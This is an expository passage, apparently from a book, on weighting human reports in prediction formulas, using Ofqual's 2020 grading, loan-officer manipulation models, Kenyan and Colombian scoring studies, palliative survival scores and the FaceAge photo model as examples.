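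The results came out on 13 August, and pupils who had lost university places protested in London and other cities. On 17 August the government dropped the calculated grades, saying in *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* that the system had produced "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes". Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, confirmed the switch to centre assessment grades in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*. Whieldon reported in *Results fiasco* that Ofqual had apologised for causing "real anguish".

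*Cancellation of GCSEs, AS and A levels in 2020* sets out the final rule, under which pupils got their teacher's grade unless the calculated grade was higher. The share with an A or better was therefore at least the 37.7% that teachers had predicted, about one and a half times the 2019 share. Taking the higher of two uncertain estimates raises results further, because it tends to keep errors that favour the pupil and discard the others.

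Taylor continued to defend the principle in *Written submission from Roger Taylor, Chair of Ofqual*. He told Parliament that teachers vary considerably in how generously they grade, and that relying on them alone might worsen social disadvantage. He added that all the teaching unions had supported the approach and that 89% of respondents to Ofqual's consultation had agreed with its aims. Those aims included giving pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved, which few people would oppose. But only 54% agreed with putting more weight on the statistics than on the teachers' grades.

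The Royal Statistical Society had objected before the results came out. According to its *RSS statement on grade adjustment in UK exams in 2020* (2020), it had offered Ofqual help in May, but Ofqual had not accepted. The Society also complained that a confidentiality agreement prevented its fellows from commenting on the chosen model. According to Research Live's *Ofqual hits back at RSS A-level criticisms*, Taylor replied that Ofqual had not stopped experts from commenting and that its approach was "normal and entirely ethical".

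In a letter to Ed Humpherson, who heads the Office for Statistics Regulation, the Society's Deborah Ashby and Sharon Witherspoon suggested using pupils' earlier results to adjust their individual grades as well as to assess the school. In Ofqual's model, a pupil's GCSE results affected the prediction for the group but not the pupil's place in the teachers' ranking. Adding those results as an input for each pupil would have given some protection against a mistaken or biased rank. But nobody had past rankings to compare with exam results, so the weight for each input would have been a guess. Ashby and Witherspoon accepted that the exam boards did not have the data to test rival models before the schools sent in their judgements.

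### 2021

Exams did not take place in 2021 either, and this time no formula changed the teachers' grades. Teachers graded pupils on the material they had been able to teach, using evidence such as mock exams, coursework and class tests, and the exam boards checked samples of the work. The share of A-level entries in England with an A or better rose again, to about 44%. By 2023, after exams had resumed, it was close to its 2019 level.

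The rise is not an exact measure of generosity, because pupils in 2021 could show their best work from several occasions and their teachers tested them only on what they had covered. But they had also missed months of normal schooling, so it is unlikely that many more of them had reached the standard that earned an A in 2019.

The studies Ofqual reviewed before the 2020 results found small and inconsistent differences between teachers' grades and exam grades by sex, age and ethnicity. Teachers tended to overpredict disadvantaged pupils' grades, but less so for those with high marks. Ofqual then compared the calculated grades with those of 2018 and 2019 and found no sign that the new process had introduced bias between groups of pupils. This is limited reassurance, because a model that starts from each school's past results will largely reproduce the existing gaps between schools.

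In 2021, Ofqual found that some gaps at the top grades had widened slightly, including for Black pupils and pupils eligible for free school meals. Teachers' judgements may have caused this, but so may the school closures, because some pupils missed far more teaching than others. Separating these causes would require exam results for the same pupils.

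## How much weight to give a report that people can bend

In large classes, Ofqual gave teachers' predicted grades no weight and used only the teachers' rankings of students. An institution can also give a report some weight, usually by fitting a model to past cases. But if nothing depended on those past reports when people wrote them, the fitted weight reflects how people reported before the model was in use. Once it is in use, people have a reason to change what they report, and a larger weight gives them more reason to do so.

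### One report and one weight

Suppose a bank wants to predict a firm's soundness, *h*, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across firms. Loan officers can judge *h* perfectly and have so far reported it honestly. The bank now starts to predict *h* by multiplying each report by a weight *b*. Because a higher weight increases the benefit of a better report, each officer inflates the report by *b* times a personal factor. This factor is small for scrupulous officers and large for bold ones, has a variance of 1, and is unrelated to *h*.

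The bank can work out the average inflation and subtract it. What remains is *h* + *bg*, where *g* is the gap between this officer's factor and the average. The prediction is *b* times that, so it misses *h* by (1 − *b*)*h* − *b*²*g*, and the expected squared error is

(1 − *b*)² + *b*⁴.

The first term is the loss from underusing the report, and the second is the loss from officers inflating their reports by different amounts.

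| Weight on the report | Error from underuse | Error from uneven inflation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The old, honest reports matched *h* exactly, so a model fitted to them would use a weight of 1. Once officers respond, using that weight is no better than ignoring the reports and calling every firm average.

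The bank will probably notice and refit its model to the new reports. The best weight for reports written under a weight of *b* is 1 / (1 + *b*²), so the first refit gives 0.5. Officers then inflate their reports less, and the next refits give 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73. The weight settles near 0.68, with an error of 0.32.

The best fixed weight is lower, at about 0.59, with an error of 0.29. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) uses this example and proves the general result that a decision-maker should commit to giving such data less weight than repeated refitting would. At 0.68 the bank is already making the best use of the reports it gets, so a slightly smaller weight would barely increase its error if the reports stayed the same. But the smaller weight also makes the reports more accurate.

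The bank will find it hard to keep the weight at 0.59, because its analysts will see that 0.74 fits the latest reports better. Switching would cut the error to 0.26 until the officers noticed, and then the error would rise to 0.37. Competition makes it even harder to hold the weight down because, as Frankel and Kartik point out, a bank that underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals. A market will therefore tend towards the refitted weight unless a government steps in or the banks collude.

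The argument depends on people inflating by different amounts. If every officer inflated by the same amount, the bank could subtract the average to recover *h* exactly and give the report full weight. The argument also assumes that the bank cares only about *h*. A college may also value skill at preparing for a test, and Frankel and Kartik show that their conclusion can reverse if the decision-maker values that skill enough.

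### Paying Kenyans to look rich

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested whether a model can account for gaming before it happens. Kenyan lenders offer small loans by phone and score applicants on their phone use. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to an app's predictions about them.

The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and used an app to collect more than 1,000 measures of their phone use, such as calls, texts and battery use. In some weeks, people's payment did not depend on how they used their phones, while in others the app offered money for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The responses showed how hard each behaviour was to fake. Texts were much easier to change than calls, and people near the top of the range for gaming ability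 found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people near the bottom.

In the last stage, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had a high income, were intelligent or matched some other description. Everyone received at least 50 shillings (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix). The researchers randomly assigned people to a standard formula, fitted to phone use in the weeks without incentives, or a robust one that accounted for how hard it is to fake phone use. Some people saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn.

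For income, the standard formula added 0.63 shillings for each call a person made and subtracted 0.40 for each text they sent. The estimated costs imply that a typical person who knew the formula would send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only one more call. The robust formula cut the weight on texts sent by almost three quarters and the weight on calls by only 13%.

The researchers measured accuracy by how far each payment was from what the person's true characteristics deserved. Across all the descriptions, the typical errors (root mean squared) were:

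| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust formula | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard formula raised its error by 23%. A robust formula that people could see had 9.3% more error than the standard formula kept hidden. When people could see the formula, the robust version had 11% less error than the standard one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For income alone, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

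These gains are modest, partly because phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, which left little accuracy for gaming to reduce. The researchers' model of behaviour had predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard formula once people could see it. The model correctly predicted which formula would do better but greatly overestimated how much gaming would hurt the standard one. People may have gamed less than expected because they had only a week to do it and a few dollars at stake.

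Björkegren and colleagues also simulated two common alternatives. Leaving out every input that is easy to fake discards useful information. Repeated refitting reaches stable weights in the bank example, but it does not always do so. In one simulation, the model alternated indefinitely between two sets of weights. Each set looked accurate on the data used to fit it, then failed when people responded to it.

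### Secret weights

In Kenya, secrecy worked for a while, as people who did not know the formula often changed their phone use in the wrong direction. But the researchers never tested people on the hidden version of a description after they had seen its formula, so the experiment does not show how long a secret would last. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a phone lender's approvals for several months, worked out its rules and took $30,000 in a day.

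Secrecy also conflicts with people's legal right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and it prevents honest applicants from spotting mistakes in their own scores.

From 1994, Colombian municipalities interviewed households to work out a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100, using answers about housing, utilities, schooling and family. In urban areas, a score of 47 or below made people eligible for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program that calculated the score, but the municipalities ran the interviews and processed the answers. Officials did not have the formula for the score at first, but received it later.

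In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2010), Camacho and Conover analysed the records of about 18 million people. At first, interviews increased before mayoral elections, because many residents believed that being interviewed was enough to qualify. Some time after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the number of people dropped suddenly just above a score of 47, and this drop grew over the following years. In the version published in 2011, they call the timing of the interviews strategic and the later behaviour corrupt.

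Recalculating the scores from the recorded answers gave the same totals in most cases, so whoever lowered the scores had mostly changed the answers rather than the totals, just as the European bank's loan officers changed debts and incomes. About 415,000 people belonged to families whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with half of the people in a national survey. Households lying separately could hardly explain why one municipality recorded about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same supervisor and data-entry clerk.

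The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which fits the idea that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. Camacho and Conover found evidence against two other explanations, a changing economy and better targeting of poor areas. But around the time officials learned the formula, residents were learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview, which put more pressure on officials to lower scores. The formula's release may therefore not explain the whole change.

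The fixed cut-off made the problem worse. In the bank example, a small exaggeration brings a small reward, but in Colombia one point could decide whether a family had health insurance. Reducing the weight of each answer would not have helped much while insurance still depended on which side of 47 the total fell.

### Audits

An audit can compare reports with other records or with what happens later. DNP, Colombia's planning department, compared the poverty records with other government databases and had found 384,000 inconsistent cases by August 2016. It planned to use 24 databases and to check some homes in person. Some of the inconsistencies may have been out-of-date answers rather than lies. This kind of audit works only for facts that another database contains, and the score might as well use the database directly for those facts.

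When a report rests on private information, the outcome may be the only way to check it, and a single outcome proves little. If a loan officer reports a 10% risk and the borrower defaults, the officer may still have been right. Suppose an officer reports 10% for borrowers whose true risk is 15%. About 15 of 100 such loans would default, which could be bad luck, since a true risk of 10% would produce about 10 defaults, give or take 3. Among 400 loans, about 60 would default, which would be hard to attribute to luck, since a 10% risk would produce about 40, give or take 6. By then the officer may have left the bank. A poverty score can't be checked this way, because no later event reveals how poor a family was on the day of the interview.

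### Paying for accurate probabilities

A **proper scoring rule** is a payment formula under which people expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, a bank could pay an officer €100 minus €100 times the squared gap between the reported probability of repayment and the outcome, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0. Suppose the officer believes that the chance is 70%. Reporting 70% earns, on average,

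100 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.3² − 0.3 × 0.7²) = €79.

Reporting either 50% or 90% earns €75 on average. A penalty equal to the gap between the report and the outcome would not work, because an officer who believed 70% would do best by reporting 100%.

The payment for accuracy does little to deter small lies. Exaggerating by 20 points costs this officer €4 on average, and exaggerating by 10 points costs only €1, so a modest bonus for getting the loan approved would outweigh either. Suppose the bonus rises steadily with the model's prediction, by €40 between 0% and 100%, and the model gives the report a weight of 0.5. The officer then earns the most on average by exaggerating by 10 points. Doubling the payment for accuracy or halving the weight would halve the exaggeration.

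Paying for accuracy therefore lets a bank give reports more weight. If the payments halved every officer's inflation in the first example, the error would become (1 − *b*)² + *b*⁴/4. The best weight would rise from 0.59 to 0.77, and the error would fall from 0.29 to 0.14.

The payment can't be made until the outcome is known, and Indian loan officers made less effort when their pay was delayed by three months. A bank also never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. In a hospital, paying by outcome would also penalise a nurse whose correct warning led to treatment that prevented the outcome she predicted.

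A prediction market also rewards accuracy. People trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. In the experiment in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers made too little use of the information in prices when some traders were trying to manipulate those prices. Merely suspecting manipulation led managers to choose worse policies even when there was none. Giving a report less weight helps only if the reduction matches the actual manipulation.

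### Asking people with no stake

An institution can also collect reports from people who gain nothing from the result, as the German researchers did with jobseekers. But a weight fitted to these reports, like the weight of 1 in the bank example, is right only if the people who report later have no stake in the result either.

Outsiders can stay disinterested for longer, but they usually know less, so their reports may be more useful as a check on a sample of cases. If independent staff visited and rated one firm in 20, a bank could estimate how much each officer inflates ratings. Household surveys served a similar purpose in Colombia. They affected nobody's benefits, and scores calculated from them showed no jump at 47.

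### From people to officials

The Kenyan participants had to make an effort to change their own behaviour, for example by giving up texts they wanted to send. An official filling in a form about someone else can change an answer with one keystroke, and is held back mainly by conscience and the risk of being caught. The Kenyan estimates of how much people game a formula are therefore a poor guide to officials, and the safe weight for officials' reports may well be lower. Officials also see hundreds of cases, so they would probably learn a secret formula before long.

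Those hundreds of cases help the institution too. A lender meets most applicants only once or twice, so it cannot tell a bold applicant from a sound one, but it can use past loans to estimate how much an officer usually inflates reports. In the bank example, the bank could again give officers' reports full weight without error if it knew each officer's personal factor. Neither this correction nor a ranking like Ofqual's would deal with a child protection worker who favours particular families.

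Frankel and Kartik's model also treats every response to the weight as gaming, but officials may look harder when their reports count for more. Chinese banks got more informative ratings after they gave individual loan officers more authority and responsibility, and an officer who knows that a rating counts for little has less reason to visit the firm. A bank that cuts the weight to discourage exaggeration may also get less careful reports, so the best weight could be higher than the model implies. A bank could test this by randomly assigning different weights to its branches and comparing how well each branch's reports predict default.

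## Predicting survival in advanced cancer: the doctor's estimate and the photograph

The Palliative Prognostic Score (PaP), which Italian doctors published in 1999, estimates whether a person with incurable cancer will live another 30 days. Patients and families want such forecasts mainly to settle their finances and plan a funeral. Few scores give a human judgement as much weight as PaP. For the Wells score, the doctor only answers yes or no, but for PaP the doctor must estimate how many weeks the patient has left.

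| PaP item | Points |
|---|---|
| Doctor's estimate of survival | 8.5 for 1–2 weeks, 6 for 3–4, 4.5 for 5–6, 2.5 for 7–10, 2 for 11–12, none for longer |
| Karnofsky rating (0 to 100, for how well the patient manages daily life) | 2.5 if 20 or lower |
| Lymphocytes as a share of white blood cells | 2.5 if below 12%, 1 if 12% to just under 20% |
| White blood cell count | 1.5 if very high, 0.5 if high |
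| Loss of appetite | 1.5 |
| Breathlessness | 1 |

The maximum score is 17.5, and the doctor's estimate can contribute up to 8.5 points. According to *Clinical Features of Patients With Hematological Malignancies*, patients who score 5.5 or less have a more than 70% chance of surviving 30 days, those who score 6 to 11 have a 30% to 70% chance, and those who score 11.5 or more have a less than 30% chance.

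Suppose a man is breathless and has stopped eating but can still get out of bed. His white cell count is high and his lymphocytes are slightly low, so he has 4 points before the doctor gives an estimate. If the doctor expects him to live more than 12 weeks, he stays at 4, in the best band. An estimate of five or six weeks takes him to 8.5, in the middle band, and one or two weeks takes him to 12.5, in the worst. If the doctor expects a patient to live more than ten weeks, that patient can't be in the worst band, because the other five items add up to at most 9 points.

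### How optimistic doctors are

Doctors tend to overestimate how long dying patients will live. In 2000, Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont compared doctors' estimates for 468 hospice patients in Chicago with how long the patients lived. Only 20% of the estimates were within a third of the actual survival time, and 63% were too long. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* cautions that studies of this kind differ greatly in how they collected estimates and defined accuracy.

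PaP's points account for this optimism because they are based on how long patients with each estimate lived. But the points work only for doctors who are about as optimistic as the Italian doctors were in the 1990s.

British specialists may be less prone to overestimating survival. Stone, Vickerstaff and colleagues (2021), in *Prognostic tools or clinical predictions*, studied 1,833 people with incurable cancer at 27 palliative care services, which aim to relieve symptoms rather than cure. In a subset of 1,432, the clinicians' median estimate of the chance of surviving 30 days was 70%, and 65% of the patients survived that long. For 60 days the figures were 50% and 47%. The Feliu nomogram, a published formula that uses blood tests and a rating of the patient's activity, gave median predictions of 50% for 30 days and 29% for 60 days, which were much too low.

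### What the other five items add

The same researchers had clinicians sort patients into PaP's three bands by their own judgement. The researchers used the doctor's answer, or the nurse's if the doctor gave none, for the 1,592 patients who also had a PaP score.

| Predicted chance of surviving 30 days | Patients in band, PaP | Survived | Patients in band, clinician | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
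| Above 70% | 794 | 87% | 790 | 85% |
| 30% to 70% | 655 | 47% | 593 | 49% |
| Below 30% | 143 | 15% | 209 | 23% |

PaP's c-statistic was 0.771, and the clinicians' bands alone give 0.759. The other five items, two of which require a blood test, therefore raised the c-statistic by about 0.01, which is small enough to be due to chance. The clinicians had usually seen that a patient was breathless or not eating, so their estimates already took some of the other items into account.

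Three bands are a crude measure, however. In a 2016 study by Hui and colleagues, which used the full range of PaP totals, the score had a c-statistic of 0.64 and the doctors' estimates alone 0.56. Stone and colleagues reply that people would use the bands in practice, and that a 30% to 70% chance is compatible with either outcome. That is a fair criticism of the bands, which left 41% of patients in the middle one, but a hospital could report the probability for each total instead.

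### PiPS: a rating instead of a forecast

PaP is hard to use when a doctor has no idea how long a patient will live. Members of Stone's group had therefore developed the Prognosis in Palliative care Study (PiPS) models, which do not use the clinician's estimate. PiPS-A has two equations that predict survival to 14 and 56 days from facts such as pulse, symptoms, a short memory test and where the cancer has spread. PiPS-B has two similar equations that add blood results. Each version sorts patients into those likely to live for days (under 14), weeks (14 to 55 days) or months (56 days or more).

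The designers wanted to avoid relying on clinicians' intuition, but all four equations include a clinician's rating of the patient's overall health from 1 (very poor) to 7 (excellent). The doctor judges the patient's current condition instead of predicting survival, and the formula uses that judgement to make the forecast. Einhorn's study of pathologists suggested this division of labour.

Stone, Kalpakidou and colleagues (2021), in *The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2)*, tested the models on the same 1,833 patients. A doctor and a nurse independently estimated whether each patient would live for days, weeks or months, and discussed any disagreement. PiPS-B and the agreed estimate were each right for 61% of the 1,484 patients with complete data.

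| | Doctor and nurse right | Doctor and nurse wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PiPS-B right | 685 | 225 |
| PiPS-B wrong | 229 | 345 |

The two estimates had different errors. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right for 77% of patients, but the table doesn't show how to choose, since the doctors were right in 229 of the 454 cases in which exactly one estimate was right. A formula with both as inputs might get part of the way to 77%, especially if it used probabilities instead of three categories. The study compared the two estimates but did not combine them.

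Without blood results, the model did worse than the staff, at 56% against 62%. This matters because one family doctor the researchers interviewed questioned whether it was ethical to take blood from people dying at home, and staff can form an impression without a blood test.

These staff were also specialists. The doctors had a median of 9 years' experience and the nurses 19. *A systematically structured review of biomarkers of dying in cancer patients* summarises a Korean study of 202 patients in which doctors' estimates were right 46.5% of the time, PiPS-A 52.0% and PiPS-B 49.5%. Stone and colleagues suggest that PiPS-B could be most useful as a second opinion where no specialist is available.

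A model that uses clinicians' ratings instead of their forecasts still needs its weights updated. The Palliative Performance Scale rates patients from 10% (bedbound and drowsy or in a coma) to 100% (fully active). Patients rated 30% lived for a median of 5 days in a large Canadian hospice study and 20 days in the British one. Bischoff, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Prognoses Associated With Palliative Performance Scale Scores in Modern Palliative Care Practice*, found that 4,479 American patients lived substantially longer than the figures clinicians commonly use would predict. One likely reason is that palliative teams now see many people earlier in their illness.

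### The surprise question

A simpler way to collect a doctor's judgement is to ask, "Would you be surprised if this patient died within the next year?" American doctors began using this "surprise question" in the 1990s to find people who might need palliative care. In a 2010 study led by Alvin Moss, 41% of the cancer patients whose death would not have surprised the doctor died within a year, compared with 3% of the others.

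Results elsewhere vary widely. Nicola White and colleagues pooled the research in 2017 and found c-statistics from 0.51 to 0.82. Doctors answering the question must each decide how likely a death has to be before it would no longer surprise them, so two doctors who agree on a 20% risk can give opposite answers.

In 2010, Lewis Cohen and colleagues built a formula to predict survival in kidney patients on dialysis. It combined whether the doctor would be surprised if the patient died with age, dementia, poor circulation in the limbs and the level of albumin, a blood protein. With the other four inputs held constant, patients whose death would not have surprised the doctor died at 2.7 times the rate of the other patients over six months.

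The best evidence on adding a doctor's estimate to a full statistical model comes from the American SUPPORT study, published in 1995. Its model of six-month survival in seriously ill hospital patients had a c-statistic of 0.78, and adding the doctors' estimates raised that to 0.82.

Machine-learning models can use more information than SUPPORT did. In 2021, Michael Gensheimer and colleagues at Stanford reported on a model trained on the records of 14,600 people with metastatic cancer, including the text of doctors' notes. Its c-statistic for one-year survival was 0.77, compared with 0.72 for the patients' radiation oncologists. The study compared the two sets of predictions but did not combine them, so it does not show how much the oncologists' estimates would have added. They might have added less than in SUPPORT, because a note that describes a patient as frail already gives the model part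 of the doctor's impression, a form of passive capture.

### Estimating age from a face

Doctors often judge whether a patient looks older or younger than their years and use this impression to decide who can tolerate a harsh treatment. Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues (2025), in *FaceAge, a deep learning system to estimate biological age from face photographs*, tried to measure how old a patient looks. One neural network finds the face in a photograph, and a second turns the face into a list of numbers and estimates an age.

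The researchers trained FaceAge on pictures of 56,304 people from the film site IMDb and from Wikipedia, and checked it on pictures of 2,547 others. They presumed all of these people were healthy. Its only task was to estimate people's real ages, and the training data included no patients and no information about deaths. If it estimates 70 for a woman of 62, the researchers treat the eight extra years as a sign that her body has aged faster than average. Some of the gap will be error, since FaceAge's estimates are off by about four years on average for people over 60.

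They then applied it to face photographs of 6,196 cancer patients, taken before radiotherapy at Dutch and American hospitals. In the largest group, 4,906 Dutch patients, each extra decade of face age was associated with a 15% higher death rate, after adjusting for actual age, sex and type of cancer. The increase was also 15% among 573 people with chest cancers, and 12% among 717 receiving palliative treatment. In those two smaller groups, actual age did not significantly predict survival.

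Much of the attention went to the finding that cancer patients look about five years older than they are. The median gap between face age and actual age was 4.55 years for people with cancer and 3.41 years for people treated for benign tumours or a very early form of breast cancer, so most of the gap may have other causes, such as clinic photographs being less flattering than pictures of film stars.

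Face age did not differ significantly between patients whom doctors had rated as more and less active. The photograph therefore seems to contain information that this formal rating lacks. Doctors may still have noticed how old the patients looked, since the rating form has no place to record it.

### The doctors' predictions with and without the program

To compare the program with people, the researchers drew 100 patients at random from the palliative group. Ten staff at Harvard-affiliated hospitals predicted whether each patient would be alive six months later. Five were senior doctors in oncology or palliative care, three were trainee oncologists and two were researchers without clinical training.

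At first they saw only the photograph. In later rounds, which seem to have included only the eight doctors, they also saw facts from the patient's chart, and then the prediction of a "FaceAge Risk Model". This model combined face age with ten facts such as cancer type, recent hospital admissions and activity rating.

| Information | c-statistic for six-month survival |
|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.61 |
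| Photograph and chart | 0.74 |
| Photograph, chart and the risk model's prediction | 0.80 |
| Risk model without a doctor | 0.81 |

People predicted survival from the photograph alone somewhat better than by guessing, though their accuracy varied a great deal. The patients whom the best senior doctor expected to die within six months lived for a median of 4.8 months, compared with 13.2 months for the rest. For the worst senior doctor, survival did not differ significantly between the two groups.

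The doctors' improvement from 0.74 to 0.80 might have been as large with a risk model that left out face age. The model also weighed the chart by a fixed rule, and formulas usually do this better than people. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *AI Tool Uses Face Photos to Estimate Biological Age* reports that FaceAge "outperformed clinicians", but the 0.81 came from the model that combined it with ten chart facts. The test needed another round, with a risk model built from the chart alone, to measure what the photograph added.

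The doctors also added nothing measurable to the risk model, since 0.80 and 0.81 are practically the same. Doctors may still have something to add, because these doctors had never met the patients. A doctor in a clinic sees how a man gets out of his chair and hears whether he runs out of breath mid-sentence, which a photograph doesn't record. The doctors also combined the model's prediction with their own view in their heads, which often wastes what people know. A fairer test would ask doctors who had examined the patients for a probability, add it to the risk model as an eleventh clinical fact, and measure how much the predictions improved.

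The study shows that a program can measure part of what a doctor notices at a glance, and measure it the same way each time. Its measurement overlaps with the doctor's impression, as a mammogram program's output overlaps with the radiologist's category for breast density. The photographs predicted survival only modestly, whether a person or the program judged them.

### Later studies

In *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy*, Lee, Haugg and colleagues (2026) applied FaceAge to 670 people aged 60 or older with early lung cancer. Each extra decade of face age was associated with a 39% higher death rate after adjusting for actual age and other factors, a stronger link than in the first study. But in the same analysis, patients whose doctors rated their activity as poor had 2.4 times the death rate of the others, a difference equivalent to about 27 extra years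 of face age. Averaging face age with an age estimated from a breathing test still gave a c-statistic of only about 0.60 for death within a year.

These patients were new to the program, but the study comes from the same group and hospital network as the first, so it is not an independent replication. Other researchers using different programs have also found that faces predict survival. *Deep Learning for Cancer Prognosis Prediction Using Portrait Photos by StyleGAN Embedding* (2023) reports that a model using portraits predicted cancer survival about as well as one using clinical records.

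FaceAge also does not give calibrated estimates of how many years a person has left, as *Uncertainty-Aware Remaining Lifespan Prediction from Images* (2025) notes. The developers have since built a larger system from more than 40 million face photographs. According to an abstract for the World Medical Innovation Forum (2025), one version estimates age and another, FaceSurvival, predicts the risk of death directly. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the work, has filed provisional patents on two such algorithms, which is a reason to want independent tests.

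### Skin tone and cosmetic surgery

Bontempi and colleagues checked the program's age estimates on a public set of photographs in which about 55% of people were not White, and found that ethnicity affected the estimates slightly. That check doesn't show whether looking old predicts death equally well in each group. The two American groups with recorded ethnicity included only 77 Black patients out of 1,290, and the Dutch hospital did not record ethnicity. In the later lung cancer study, 95% of patients were White. These numbers are too small to show that the link between looking old and survival holds for everyone. Ethnic categories are also a rough stand-in for skin tone.

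Cosmetic changes could mislead the program. Actors in the training pictures may have had surgery or retouched photographs, which could teach the program to associate smooth faces with higher ages. Patients may have had surgery too, and a facelift can make someone look years younger without improving their health. A doctor might notice the scars or ask about surgery. *AI tool uses selfies to predict biological age and cancer survival* (The Star, May 2025) reported that the team was still testing the effects of make-up, surgery and lighting.

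So far, the patients have had no reason to look younger for the camera. Bontempi and colleagues warn that insurers might one day use such estimates to decide whom to cover. An applicant who knew this could wear make-up and choose softer light, which would be much easier than changing months of phone records.

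## Recorded conversations, ward sensors and new financial data

FaceAge measures part of what a doctor notices in a face. Other systems now transcribe consultations, track patients' movements on wards, interview job applicants and use satellite images to count cars outside shops. Such data often leave people with less to add, but can also make a person's report more useful.

### What a sensor does to a nurse's flag

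Among the patients with a 20% risk in the earlier example, a nurse flags 60% of those who will deteriorate and 10% of those who will not. Her flag raises the c-statistic within the group from 0.5 to 0.75. If the hospital installs a camera that picks out exactly the same patients, because it responds to the same grey skin, the camera alone raises the c-statistic to 0.75 and her flag adds nothing.

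If the camera is as accurate as the nurse and its mistakes are unrelated to hers, combining the two gives about 0.86. Her flag then adds 0.11, less than half of what it adds without the camera.

The opposite can happen too. Imagine 400 patients recovering from surgery. A nurse records whether each patient is in pain, and a wristband records whether the patient lies still. Lying still in pain and moving about without pain are both normal. A patient who is in pain but keeps moving may be confused, and one who lies still without pain may have had too much morphine. Suppose there are 100 patients in each of the four combinations, and only those in the two unusual ones do badly.

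| | Lies still | Moves about |
|---|---|---|
| In pain | 100 patients, none deteriorate | 100 patients, all deteriorate |
| Not in pain | 100 patients, all deteriorate | 100 patients, none deteriorate |

Half of the patients in pain deteriorate, and so do half of the others, so the nurse's entry alone doesn't help predict deterioration. The same is true of the wristband reading, but together the two predict every case. Before the hospital bought the wristbands, an analyst would have told the nurses to stop recording pain. The two sources can also be useful only together when they predict less well. If 30% of the patients with an odd combination deteriorate and 10% of the others do, each source alone still has a c-statistic of 0.5, and the two together reach 0.66.

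Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, call two signals complements if each becomes more valuable once the other is available, and substitutes if each becomes less valuable. Their definitions are strict because this must hold in every decision for which someone might use the signals. The nurse and the camera with unrelated mistakes are neither complements nor substitutes in this sense. If only one of them exists, a patient it flags has a 60% risk. If both flag the same patient, the risk is 90%. A hospital that sends for the intensive care team only above 80% would not do so on the nurse's flag alone, but would if the camera also flagged the patient. The camera therefore makes her flag more useful for this decision, even though it makes it less useful for ranking patients.

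Knowing what a sensor records is therefore not enough to tell how much a person's observations will still add to a prediction. To find out, a hospital would have to fit four models to the same patients, using the existing record alone, the record and the nurse's flag, the record and the sensor data, and all three. If the flag improves the prediction less when the sensor data are included, the sensor supplies some of the same information as the flag.

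### Consulting rooms and wards

Many doctors now use software that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the note. The transcript can give a prediction model the patient's own words, in addition to what the doctor chose to write in the medical record. If a patient says he suddenly lost his breath while filling the kettle, a model with the transcript could use that remark, and the doctor's suspicion of a lung clot would then add less new information.

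The transcript also contains the doctor's words. A doctor who asks about a swollen calf and then about recent flights probably suspects a clot, and a model trained on transcripts would learn to raise its estimate of the risk when doctors ask such questions. The transcript passively captures the doctor's judgment, so a model that predicted well from transcripts would not show that the doctor had become unnecessary.

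Clinics buy visit-transcription software mostly to save time. In a trial published in 2025, Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA randomised 238 doctors and measured how long they spent writing notes. They did not test whether transcripts improve predictions, or whether doctors could still improve on a model that had them. A hospital that keeps its transcripts could find out by asking doctors, at the end of each visit, how likely the predicted outcome is.

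Ward monitors detect many problems that nurses miss. In 2015, Zhuo Sun and colleagues reported on 833 patients at the Cleveland Clinic who wore continuous oxygen monitors after surgery, with the readings hidden from staff. The nurses' routine checks missed 90% of the episodes in which a patient's oxygen saturation stayed below 90% for at least an hour. This is a strong case for the monitors, but we can learn little from it about nurses' worry, which often rests on how a patient looks and talks.

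Monitors could even make nurses' worry harder to infer. CONCERN infers it partly from the extra sets of vital signs that nurses take. If a chest patch measures a patient's pulse every minute, a worried nurse has less reason to take it at three in the morning. That sign of her worry would then be missing from the record, and the hospital would have to ask her about it.

Cameras record something closer to what a nurse sees. In 2019, Anis Davoudi and colleagues used cameras, movement sensors, and light and sound meters in the rooms of 22 intensive care patients. Delirious patients differed from the others in their facial expressions and movements. The researchers identified delirium with a standard test that a person carries out at the bedside, so a program trained on the results can at best reproduce that person's answer. Finding out whether the person still has something to add would require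 data on later events, such as deaths or falls, and 22 patients are far too few for that.

### An AI interviews, a recruiter decides

Since the 1950s, research on prediction formulas has favoured having people make the observations and a formula combine them. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested nearly the reverse, with software gathering the information and a person making the decision.

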